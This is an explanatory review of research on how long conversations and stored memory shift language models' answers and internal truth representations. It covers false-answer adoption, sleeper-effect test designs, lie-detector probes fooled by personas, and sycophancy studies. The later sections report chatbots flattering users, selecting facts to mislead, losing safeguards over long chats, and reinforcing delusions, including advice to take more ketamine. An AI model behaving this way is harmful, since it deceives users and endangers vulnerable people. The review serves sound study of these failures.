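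A later control kept the final request the same and changed only the earlier conversation. Of 46 questions on which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted the false answer, it answered 16 correctly with the full history and 42 correctly when the history contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. Qwen 3.5 4B and an 8B DeepSeek model recovered in most cases even with the full history, and neither showed a reliable difference between the two histories. The Llama result also depends on small details of the procedure, since an earlier run with the full history produced only 7 correct answers instead of 16.

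An incorrect answer here doesn't always repeat the false claim. In an earlier set of 126 cases from five models with the full history, 68 answers were correct, 20 repeated the false claim, 36 hedged or abstained, and two did something else.

Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models, with between 20 and 120 billion weights, through online services. These models adopted the false answer in only 4% to 22% of cases. When the user asked them to set the claims aside, they gave the correct answer in 79 of 87 cases, compared with 75 in a fresh context. This apparent full recovery depends on the request. In another test on 32 of these cases, two GPT-OSS models repeated the false answer 13 times when the pushes stayed in the history and only once when neutral text replaced them.

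The researchers found, as Shnaidman did, that removing the history restores most answers. They also tried a rule that checks any changed answer by asking the model twice in fresh contexts. The rule eliminated the false answers that had persisted (2 of 200), but it also reduced the number of genuine corrections that the models retained from 163 of 200 to zero, because the evidence for those corrections was in the history too.

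*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that persuasion in one interaction can also change how an AI agent carries out a later, unrelated task, even when the final output looks normal.

### Five unrelated exchanges later

To test the effect of delay, Dutta and colleagues inserted very short, unrelated exchanges between the adoption and the next question, such as a request to name a primary colour or to reply with the word "noted". The table shows the number of correct and false answers immediately and after five exchanges. "Polite" pushes express doubt or a memory of a different answer, and "mixed" cases come from twelve different single pushes.

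| Model, pushes and final question | Cases | Correct: at once, then later | False: at once, then later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, polite, same wording | 47 | 24, 33 | 14, 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, polite, new wording | 47 | 29, 37 | 8, 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mixed, same wording | 70 | 1, 4 | 32, 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mixed, new wording | 70 | 11, 27 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, mixed, same wording | 50 | 45, 46 | 5, 3 |
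| DeepSeek-R1 8B, mixed, new wording | 50 | 32, 35 | 18, 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, mixed, same wording | 60 | 43, 42 | 11, 17 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, mixed, new wording | 60 | 38, 34 | 22, 25 |

The first row points in the opposite direction from a sleeper effect. Correct answers rose from 24 to 33 of 47, and false answers halved. But the researchers did not test this change for statistical significance, and the totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If nine answers became correct and none became incorrect, the gain would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). If 14 became correct and five became incorrect, the evidence for the same net gain would be weak (p = 0.06).

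They did test the effect of delay in three of the other rows, which had mixed pushes and the same wording. The share of correct answers changed by 2 to 4 percentage points, in no case reliably. They also tested delays of one, three and ten exchanges on another set of cases, but report only that recovery varied with the model, the wording and the delay, without giving the counts.

The nearest thing to growth in the table is Qwen 3.5 4B, whose pushed false answers rose from 11 to 17 of 60 when the question kept its wording. Its correct answers hardly changed, while replies that were neither correct nor the pushed answer fell from six to one. Nobody tested this rise either. One rise of this size among eight comparisons is not surprising, especially as the 60 cases are not independent, because they include the same questions with different pushes.

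Even a reliable rise here would not be a sleeper effect. In a sleeper effect, the recipient has a reason to distrust the message and rejects it at first. Nothing had given the model a reason to distrust the claim here, and in every case in the table the model had just accepted it.

### Pushes at the start, at the end or spread out

Another of their experiments avoids this selection by including every question that a model had answered correctly, whether or not the model later gave way. It compares three ways of arranging the same four pushes in a four-turn conversation: spread over all four turns, packed into the last turn just before the question, or packed into the first turn and followed by filler. The researchers scripted the model's replies as neutral acknowledgements and scored only the final answer. The table shows how often that answer was the false one.

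| Model | Spread over four turns | All in the last turn | All in the first turn, then filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 51 of 110 | 21 of 110 | 12 of 110 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69 of 105 | 59 of 105 | 59 of 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 57 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 15 of 80 |

Dutta and colleagues tested whether spacing out the pushes matters. Qwen gave false answers in 46% of cases when the four pushes were spaced out, against 19% when they all came at the end. The other two models showed no reliable difference. The scripted replies may contribute to Qwen's result. In the spaced version, "I have noted that statement" directly follows a push and could read as a small concession, whereas in the other version it follows filler.

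The researchers ran a related test on different cases, after the models had adopted the false answer. Llama 3.2 3B gave the false answer in 46 of 52 cases when the pushes were spaced out, compared with 38 when the same pushes came together at the end. The other two models showed no clear effect. Spacing therefore mattered for Qwen before it adopted the false answer and for Llama afterwards, which doesn't support any general rule about spaced persuasion.

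The last two columns of the table also test the effect of delay, though the researchers did not analyse them that way. Both columns use the same four pushes in one message, but in one the question comes immediately and in the other it comes after filler. With the filler, DeepSeek's false answers fell from 58 to 15 of 80, Qwen's fell from 21 to 12 of 110, and Llama's stayed at 59. None of the three models became more likely to accept the claim after a delay.

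This is the best available evidence on how an argument's influence changes with distance, and it suggests that the influence fades or stays stable. It has two weaknesses. The filler was a string of disconnected words that included "without adding evidence", which may itself have affected the answer. Moving the pushes away from the question also changes how much the final message seems like a direct request for the false answer, in addition to adding a delay.

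### A claim marked as unverified

A sleeper effect also requires a discounting cue. Dutta and colleagues came closest to testing one, using 167 saved conversations in which Qwen 3.5 4B or Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer. They rewrote the user's earlier messages so that the false claim appeared either as the user's own assertion or as a quotation explicitly marked as unverified. The models then gave the false answer in 70 of the 167 cases with the assertion and in 13 with the quotation.

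Almost all of this difference comes from Llama, whose false answers fell by 58.1 percentage points with the quotation. They fell by 4.1 points for Qwen, which seldom gave the false answer in either version. In the quotation version, the user no longer endorses the claim and the text also carries a warning, so the comparison can't show which change matters.

The same experiment helps answer the question that Shnaidman left open. The researchers also replaced the model's own false answer with an unverified quotation, and this had only a small effect on later answers, reliably within 10 percentage points in either direction. In these two models, the lasting influence therefore seems to come mainly from the user's claim rather than from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier answer.

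Shnaidman's controls include a similar comparison on all seven models. Each control put a sentence or two about the wrong answer before the question, without any pushing. The last row repeats the result for the three pushes.

| Earlier text about the wrong answer | Average gap |
|---|---|
| "Some people mention" it | 0.165 |
| It is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A previous user claimed it, which is not evidence | 0.046 |
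| Three pushes by the user | 0.303 |

Warning that an answer was incorrect removed more than half of the influence of merely mentioning it, but the answer was still seven percentage points more likely than in a clean context. This resembles the human experiments in which the cue only partly cancelled the message, and those experiments rarely produced a sleeper effect.

Attributing a claim to its source without adding a warning may not reduce the claim's influence. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses between software packages using descriptions written by their publishers. When the researchers rewrote a misleading description as a quotation from its publisher, the description kept its full influence. The agent repeated the attribution and then reasoned as though the claim were established.

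All of these measurements came soon after the warning. Dutta and colleagues varied both the warning and the delay in one paper, but they don't report an experiment that combines the two, so their results can't show whether a discounted claim later regains its influence.

### The missing test

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that varies a message, a warning and a delay together in a language model. The nearest reference to the human sleeper effect is in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), which is about agents that store notes between sessions. It cites the effect to help explain how content without a reliable source can keep its influence.

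The missing experiment needs four kinds of conversation. For example, the message could be an article with several good arguments that copper bracelets relieve arthritis, and the warning a later note stating that the article's conclusion is false. One conversation would contain the article and then the note, one only the article, one only the note, and one neither. Unrelated text of the same length would replace whatever is missing.

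In two separate copies of the conversation, the experimenter then asks whether copper bracelets relieve arthritis, directly after this material in one and after a long stretch of neutral text in the other. Pratkanis and colleagues also used intervening material as the delay in their computer experiments, but each participant could give an opinion on a topic after only one delay. With a model, the experimenter can test the same topic at every delay.

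The figures below are invented and show what a sleeper effect would look like. They give the probability of "yes".

| Conversation | At once | After neutral text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and note | 6% | 20% | +14 points |
| Article only | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Note only | 4% | 5% | +1 point |
| Neither | 5% | 6% | +1 point |

The effect of the note is the difference between the first two rows. It is 44 points at once and 20 points later, a loss of 24. The change in the first row follows from this:

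change with article and note = change with article only + loss in the effect of the note

Here the net change is −10 + 24 = 14. A discounted message gains influence only if the warning loses more of its effect than the message does, which is how the differential-decay account explains the effect in humans. If both lose the same amount, the message's influence doesn't visibly change.

### What would count as an absolute sleeper effect

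Applied to a model, the definition used by Kumkale and Albarracín and the conditions that Gruder and colleagues set for a fair test give four requirements:

1. The article alone makes "yes" more likely at once, and still does after the neutral text.
2. With the article and the note, "yes" starts close to its level in the conversation with neither, and not below it.
3. With the article and the note, "yes" becomes more likely after the neutral text.
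4. That rise is larger than the change with neither, and larger than the change with the note alone.

Experiments on people often leave out the note-only conversation, but it matters here. A note that calls a claim false may make a model less likely than usual to answer "yes", as the overreactions in Park and colleagues' experiment suggest. If the note's effect then fades, "yes" will become more likely even if the article has no effect. The note-only conversation would show the same rise.

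Several other results could look like a sleeper effect if the experimenter left out one of the conversations. Each cell in the next table gives the probability measured immediately, followed by the probability after the neutral text.

| Result | Article and note | Article only | Note only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes because the article loses influence | 6%, 6% | 50%, 20% | 5%, 5% | 5%, 5% |
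| The note first backfires, then wears off | 1%, 5% | 50%, 40% | 1%, 5% | 5%, 5% |
| The neutral text makes "yes" more likely everywhere | 6%, 16% | 50%, 58% | 5%, 15% | 5%, 15% |

The experimenter should decide in advance whether to measure the change in probability or in log-odds, because when the probability is near zero, a large rise in log-odds can be a tiny rise in probability. Such a rise would still be worth reporting as a hidden shift.

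### Why a model might pass

A model could plausibly show the effect without forgetting anything. Text near the end of the context often has unusually strong influence. For example, a single refusal nearly stopped a many-shot attack when it came last but did little when it came first. A warning placed between an article and the question would have the same advantage. Adding neutral text after the warning would remove that advantage, so the warning could lose more influence than the article, which never had it.

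This suggests two additions to the test. Measuring after one short unrelated exchange would show whether the effect appears as soon as the warning is no longer last, or builds up as the text gets longer. Putting the warning before the article would show whether order matters as much as it did in people. If the mechanism is right, a warning that comes first should lose little of its effect, because its position never gave it an advantage.

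However, the results on early and late pushes give some reason to expect failure. In the DeepSeek model, filler removed most of the pushes' influence. If an article's influence faded as quickly, little would be left to recover once the warning had weakened. The test therefore needs a message whose effect survives the delay, and the effect of arguments may last longer than that of bare assertions.

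### Making the warning work first

A model that ignores the warning from the start cannot show a sleeper effect. This is a practical problem because models differ greatly in how they respond to information about a source. In an experiment in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source suggested a wrong answer and the prompt stated how often that source was correct. The table gives the paper's measure of how often the models followed the suggestion.

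| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Telling Gemma that the source is usually wrong would be an effective discounting cue. The Qwen model in this experiment followed a source that was right 20% of the time as readily as one that was right 90% of the time, so the cue had no effect for a delay to weaken. An explicit note that the conclusion is false may work on more models than a reliability figure does, as it did in people.

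A pilot study can identify topics on which the article persuades the model and the note cancels that effect. The main experiment should then use new wordings of the article, the note and the question. If the experimenter reuses the pilot's measurements as starting values, topics that scored low by chance will tend to score higher afterwards. The same problem affects the human studies.

The model's own replies also need to be controlled. If the model writes "I don't believe this" after reading the note, it may later answer "no" only to be consistent with that reply. Using the same scripted acknowledgements in all four conversations removes this difference between them. A separate version could ask the model to list the article's main arguments before it sees the note, since participants in the successful human studies did something similar.

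### Checking whether the model can still name the warning

In another set of copies, the experimenter should ask what reason the conversation gave for doubting the article, because a model can know about a source without using that knowledge. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports that some models that could identify the more reliable of two sources gave its record little weight in their final choice, while others that identified it about as well gave its record much more weight.

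If "yes" becomes more likely while the model can still repeat the warning, the result would resemble dissociation, in which people remember the source but don't connect it with the claim. If the model can no longer repeat the warning, the explanation would be closer to forgetting, which could happen even with the full text in the context. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), several models were almost perfect at judging where information had come from in one format, but did much worse in another that chained the trials together.

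The main test should run without software that summarises old turns, since a summary may drop the warning altogether. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes stored memory turning hearsay into settled fact in this way. That would be a form of delayed influence, but it would come from the software around the model, so it needs its own experiment.

The neutral text should be much longer than the one-line exchanges used so far, ranging from a few hundred to many thousands of tokens. Experiments should also use several different neutral texts, because even text without an argument can change a model's answers to individual questions, as Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found with invented words. With only one neutral text, researchers could mistake such a change for a sleeper effect on some topics.

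The number of topics matters more than the number of repetitions, because testing the same article repeatedly shows only how a model responds to that article. For each topic, the experimenter can subtract the change with neither text from the change with both. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across topics, the experiment needs about 126 topics for an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 5 points, or about 32 topics for a rise of 10 points.

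## Does a long conversation change what the model represents as true, or only what it says?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers and the probabilities they assign to them. If a model agrees, after a long argument, that copper bracelets relieve arthritis, it might now represent the claim as true, or it might only be giving a reply that fits the conversation. Some researchers have looked for the difference in models' internal activity. That activity can change within a few turns, but it is still unclear what the change means.

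### How a probe works, and how it can mislead

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand. A linear probe is a formula that turns such a list into one score:

score = c₁ × first number + c₂ × second number + … + constant

To build a truth probe, researchers give the model statements that they know to be true or false and record the numbers that make up its internal activity for each one. They then use a standard statistical method to find the coefficients (c₁, c₂ and so on) that best separate the true statements from the false ones. The coefficients define a "truth direction", and a statement gets a higher score the further its activity lies along that direction.

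This procedure will use any difference between the true and false examples, whether or not that difference is truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on statements without the word "not" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked false negated statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether the words in a sentence are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are, would behave the same way.

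*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can track the expected answer instead of the truth. It uses a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish them. Jayabahu tested such a probe on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival. On conversations with rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same internal activity.

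A reversed reading therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents what is true. But the second probe's task was easier than it would be in most conversations, because the prompt stated the secret and the probe may have detected a copy of it.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) conducted the main study of probes over conversations, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mostly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions with known answers. They added each question to the end of a conversation, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and read the model's activity at that word. Their margin is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false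 answers as truer overall.

In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two wrong answers followed. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative over the next two turns. This probe might have been tracking the expected answer, as in Jayabahu's game, so for the main experiments the researchers trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day text, always labelling answers by whether they were true.

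They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. After a few turns, the margin turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The facts about consciousness are disputed, but the chakras conversation gave the same result on less ambiguous questions.

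Gemma's stated answers changed too. The table gives the percentage that matched the factual answer.

| Questions | Fresh context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

In this experiment, the probe's readings and the model's answers changed together, so there was no evidence that the model said one thing while representing another. A change of belief would produce this result, but so would a probe that tracks whatever the model is about to say.

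A live conversation with Gemma, using nearly the same user messages, had much the same effect as the replayed one. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science-fiction stories changed the margin much less. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed it, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more.

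The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user said that the model had been under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the scripted answer called them misleading. The margin on chakras questions moved substantially back towards the factual answers but stayed negative. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

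The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and barely present in the 4B version. All of these results come from a handful of conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions.

### A belief, a role or a change in the probe

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model is playing a role set by the conversation. This view explains why the margin changes with the speaker and why an openly fictional story has less effect.

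But a model that updated its beliefs could produce much the same results. The self-critique gave the model reasons to distrust the earlier claims, and such new evidence should also cause a partial return to the facts. An assistant's assertion in a conversation may be a reason to believe the claim, whereas a story about people living in the Sun is no reason to think that they do. The swings in the argument are harder to explain as changes of belief, since both sides' reasons stay in the context. But the strong influence of the most recent text could still cause them, even if the model isn't playing a role.

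A third possibility is that the conversation changed what the probe's direction means. The researchers found an example of this when they pushed Gemma's activity along a related direction just before it answered. The push made "yes" more likely in a fresh context and after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation.

### What a role does without a conversation

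In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) isolated the effect of a role by assigning it in a short prompt, with no arguments. They tested 15 historical personas on Llama 3.3 70B, comparing falsehoods that a persona would have believed, such as Darwin's belief in an ether that carries light, with falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. The model adopted the persona's identity in every test, but the probe gave both kinds of falsehood similar scores. Up to 32 example exchanges about the persona's life had a similarly small effect.

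Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models further, which changes their weights in a way a conversation can't. The results give an idea of what a deeper change would look like. They challenged each model on a false claim it had made and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Further training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
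|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer character-training method | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in general. That row used different false claims from the other two, so the comparison is rough. Still, the longer character training made the model defend its claims about as firmly as the harmful data did, but shifted the probe less than half as much. So a firm defence is weak evidence that a model represents a claim as true.

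von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that persona prompts can fool many probes. They placed true and false answers after prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and tested eight existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Several ranked the answers worse than chance, with AUROCs as low as 0.33. Further tests showed that many of the probes tracked how likely an answer was or whether it obeyed the instructions.

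The researchers then trained a new probe partly on questions whose prompts required the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on the two Gemma models, so it could still pick out the answers the model would normally give.

One of those models was Gemma 3 27B, the model whose probe readings flipped in the chakras conversation. The opposite-day examples in the training data for Lampinen's probe should have provided a similar correction, but its readings flipped anyway. Perhaps a conversation changes a model more deeply than a one-line role does. The two probes also read different tokens, and Lampinen's may still have tracked something other than truth. Nobody seems to have applied the newer probe to the chakras conversation, which would be the most direct test.

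### Signals that disagree after a single push

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured several signals in the same short conversations. He trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and applied it unchanged after the user's next message. When the model merely repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also rose when the model adopted a correct answer and fell when the user talked it out of one. The probe apparently tracked the answer the model had settled on. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern, but the pattern did not hold up on new questions for four other models.

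Tran also asked Qwen whether its own answer was true. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. But the model's judgments of its own answers still separated right from wrong as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.86. When it abandoned a correct answer, the probability it gave that its answer was true fell by 0.85 on average. If it made these judgments with the whole conversation in its context, it was giving answers that it could still recognise as false. This is the clearest sign here that persuasion changed what a model said but not what it represented, though it comes from one small model and one round of persuasion.

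An ordinary truth probe might miss such a case. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) worked across several kinds of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying.

### When context ought to change the reading

A truth reading can change with context without being faulty, because new evidence should change a model's conclusions. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June, and it follows statements that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there.

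The researchers trained one probe on Llama 2 7B without any such statements. It gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when the answers appeared alone, 0.78 after supporting statements and 0.24 after contradicting ones. But unrelated statements, or strings of random characters, moved the probe's score for an answer about as far as relevant statements did.

The chakras experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation's content. Lampinen and colleagues asked unrelated questions after a conversation about chakras, but they didn't ask about chakras after an unrelated conversation of the same length. The science-fiction stories don't provide that control, because the questions asked with them were about the stories.

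Schouten and colleagues also altered Llama 2 13B's internal activity for the supporting statements, moving it towards "false" along the truth direction. The probability of the answers those statements supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses something along that direction to draw conclusions, and that the direction doesn't only reflect the coming reply. The effect is modest, and the researchers measured it with the same probe direction they had used to cause it.

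Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. They used multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, because on questions with one right answer an inconsistency may only reflect how well the model can solve the problem. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics made beliefs more consistent but also led to more logical failures, so the consistency of a model's visible reasoning is a poor guide to the consistency of its beliefs. By the same logic, if a model defended chakras coherently, that would not show that it had come to believe in them.

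### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Telling the model only that the role-play is over, without giving any reason against the claims, would be more informative than the self-critique. The experimenter could then ask questions that depend on a claim without mentioning it, as Sturgeon and colleagues did. The model should still reason from the claim if it had come to believe it, but not if it was only playing a role.

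Researchers could check the probe by training a new one inside several conversations of the same kind, using facts with known answers, and testing it on a conversation left out of the training. If the new probe ranks the factual answers correctly where the old one reverses them, the model still carries the information, and the old probe's direction no longer represents what it did before.

Researchers also disagree about how much probes can establish. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods based on internal activity are too fragile unless behaviour supports them. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, are more optimistic. They judge belief-like representations by accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity, and report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that steering along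 probe directions reliably changes behaviour. The flips in Lampinen's conversations are a problem for uniformity, which requires a representation to work the same way across topics.

### What is stored and what is lost

Unlike a person, a model with its full context keeps both the message and the warning, along with the internal activity they produced. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) estimates that when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first 100, it draws on 64,000 separate signals from earlier positions, each made up of 128 numbers. These signals do not fade as the conversation continues, and the software can recompute them from the text.

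The quick reversals in Gemma also don't look like forgetting. The margin swung with each speaker and partly recovered after one exchange, even though all the earlier text was still in the context. This is closer to Albarracín and colleagues' finding that people rebuild an opinion from whatever comes to mind when asked. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings right after each conversation, with no neutral text in between, so their experiments could not have detected a sleeper effect.

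## What are the risks in long conversations and stored memory?

Gradual influence could cause harm when a user's repeated pressure overcomes a model's safeguards, when documents bias an AI agent's later judgments, or when a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's mistaken beliefs. Safeguards have failed in long conversations, and users have developed false beliefs while talking to chatbots, but these cases don't show how much of the harm came from influence building up over time. The evidence about documents comes from experiments. Stored memory adds another risk because software that summarizes old conversations can keep a claim but drop the reason to doubt it.

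### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

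OpenAI gave no failure rates. Its example is consistent with an effect that accumulates over the conversation, but also with a small, constant chance of failure at each message. If that chance were 0.1%, 39% of 500-message conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. The example also isn't clearly a case of persuasion, because the user may not be trying to change the model's answer.

OpenAI has since announced parental controls and plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*). In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It had also tested its latest models on long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and estimated that the models were over 95% reliable on them.

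In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026), short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. With this and related training, safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, but a 50% improvement is possible only if ChatGPT had previously responded safely in at most two thirds of the suicide and self-harm cases. The October and May figures therefore probably come from tests of very different difficulty, and neither measures how often safeguards fail in ordinary use.

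### Does a shared history make a model more agreeable?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without history, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile, a short description of the student distilled from that conversation. The table gives the sycophancy rate without history and the estimated change in percentage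 points.

| Model | Rate without history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Jain and colleagues included a control of similar length, made of unrelated synthetic conversations with no information about the student. This control raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, about as much as the real conversations did. For these two models, the effect of a long conversation seems to come mostly from having other text in the context. The control raised Llama's rate by 15 points, but that figure excludes the 55% of synthetic histories that made Llama produce nonsense.

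The memory profiles had a much larger effect on three models, but the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They also built the profiles with their own prompts, because companies don't give outside developers access to their chatbots' memory features.

The estimates are less precise than they look. The statistical model allows the effect to differ by gender and politics, so the changes in the table strictly apply only to the model's reference group, the eight students out of 38 participants who were neither men nor liberals. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss them.

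In a second test, the students rated how well explanations of political topics matched their own views. The conversation history made no significant difference on average, but it brought the explanations closer to a student's views when the model could infer those views accurately.

The experiment shows that a model can behave differently for a user with a stored profile than in a test without one. It doesn't show whether a model becomes more agreeable as a conversation goes on, because it didn't measure sycophancy at successive points.

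### When user and chatbot reinforce each other

Journalists reported the best-known cases of mutual reinforcement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user became convinced over 300 hours of conversation that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. The paper also cites a support group's count of almost 300 cases, and reporting that links serious ones to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits.

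Clinical evidence is starting to appear. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of patient records that found instances of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of its psychiatrist authors have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but cautions that such reports can't establish the cause.

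OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 490,000 people, based on the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues cite. The estimate includes anyone who shows such signs while using ChatGPT, whether or not the chatbot contributed to those signs.

Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot and its user can strengthen each other's beliefs. The chatbot validates a user's suspicion, the user expresses it more strongly, and the stronger message becomes part of the context for the next reply. They named the paper after *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share a delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the label attributes psychosis to the chatbot, and points out that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases were suffering from.

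To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 ten-turn conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. More paranoia on either side led to more on the other. But they had told the simulated users to show different levels of paranoia and given the chatbot one of six manners, some of them paranoid, to represent how a long conversation might change it. The simulation therefore includes no people and assumes some of the drift it is meant to explain.

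### A spiral in which only the user changes

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who wants to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts out undecided and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently assigns to it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports a fact that supports the opinion she has just voiced, or makes something up if neither does.

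The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). If the first reply supports the false answer, her confidence in that answer rises from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice that answer next, and a second reply supporting it raises her confidence to 69%. Once replies supporting the false answer outnumber those supporting the true one by 12, her confidence passes 99%, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

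Half of the simulated conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic ended in a spiral. Spirals were rare with an impartial chatbot but significantly more common when even 10% of replies were sycophantic.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a chatbot can still mislead the user by choosing which true facts to present. A true fact picked at random favours the false answer 40% of the time, but at least one of two such facts will favour it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

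Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced spirals much further. The risk was still above normal when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell when sycophancy was more frequent and easier to notice. The chatbot misled warned users more by selecting true facts than by inventing false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

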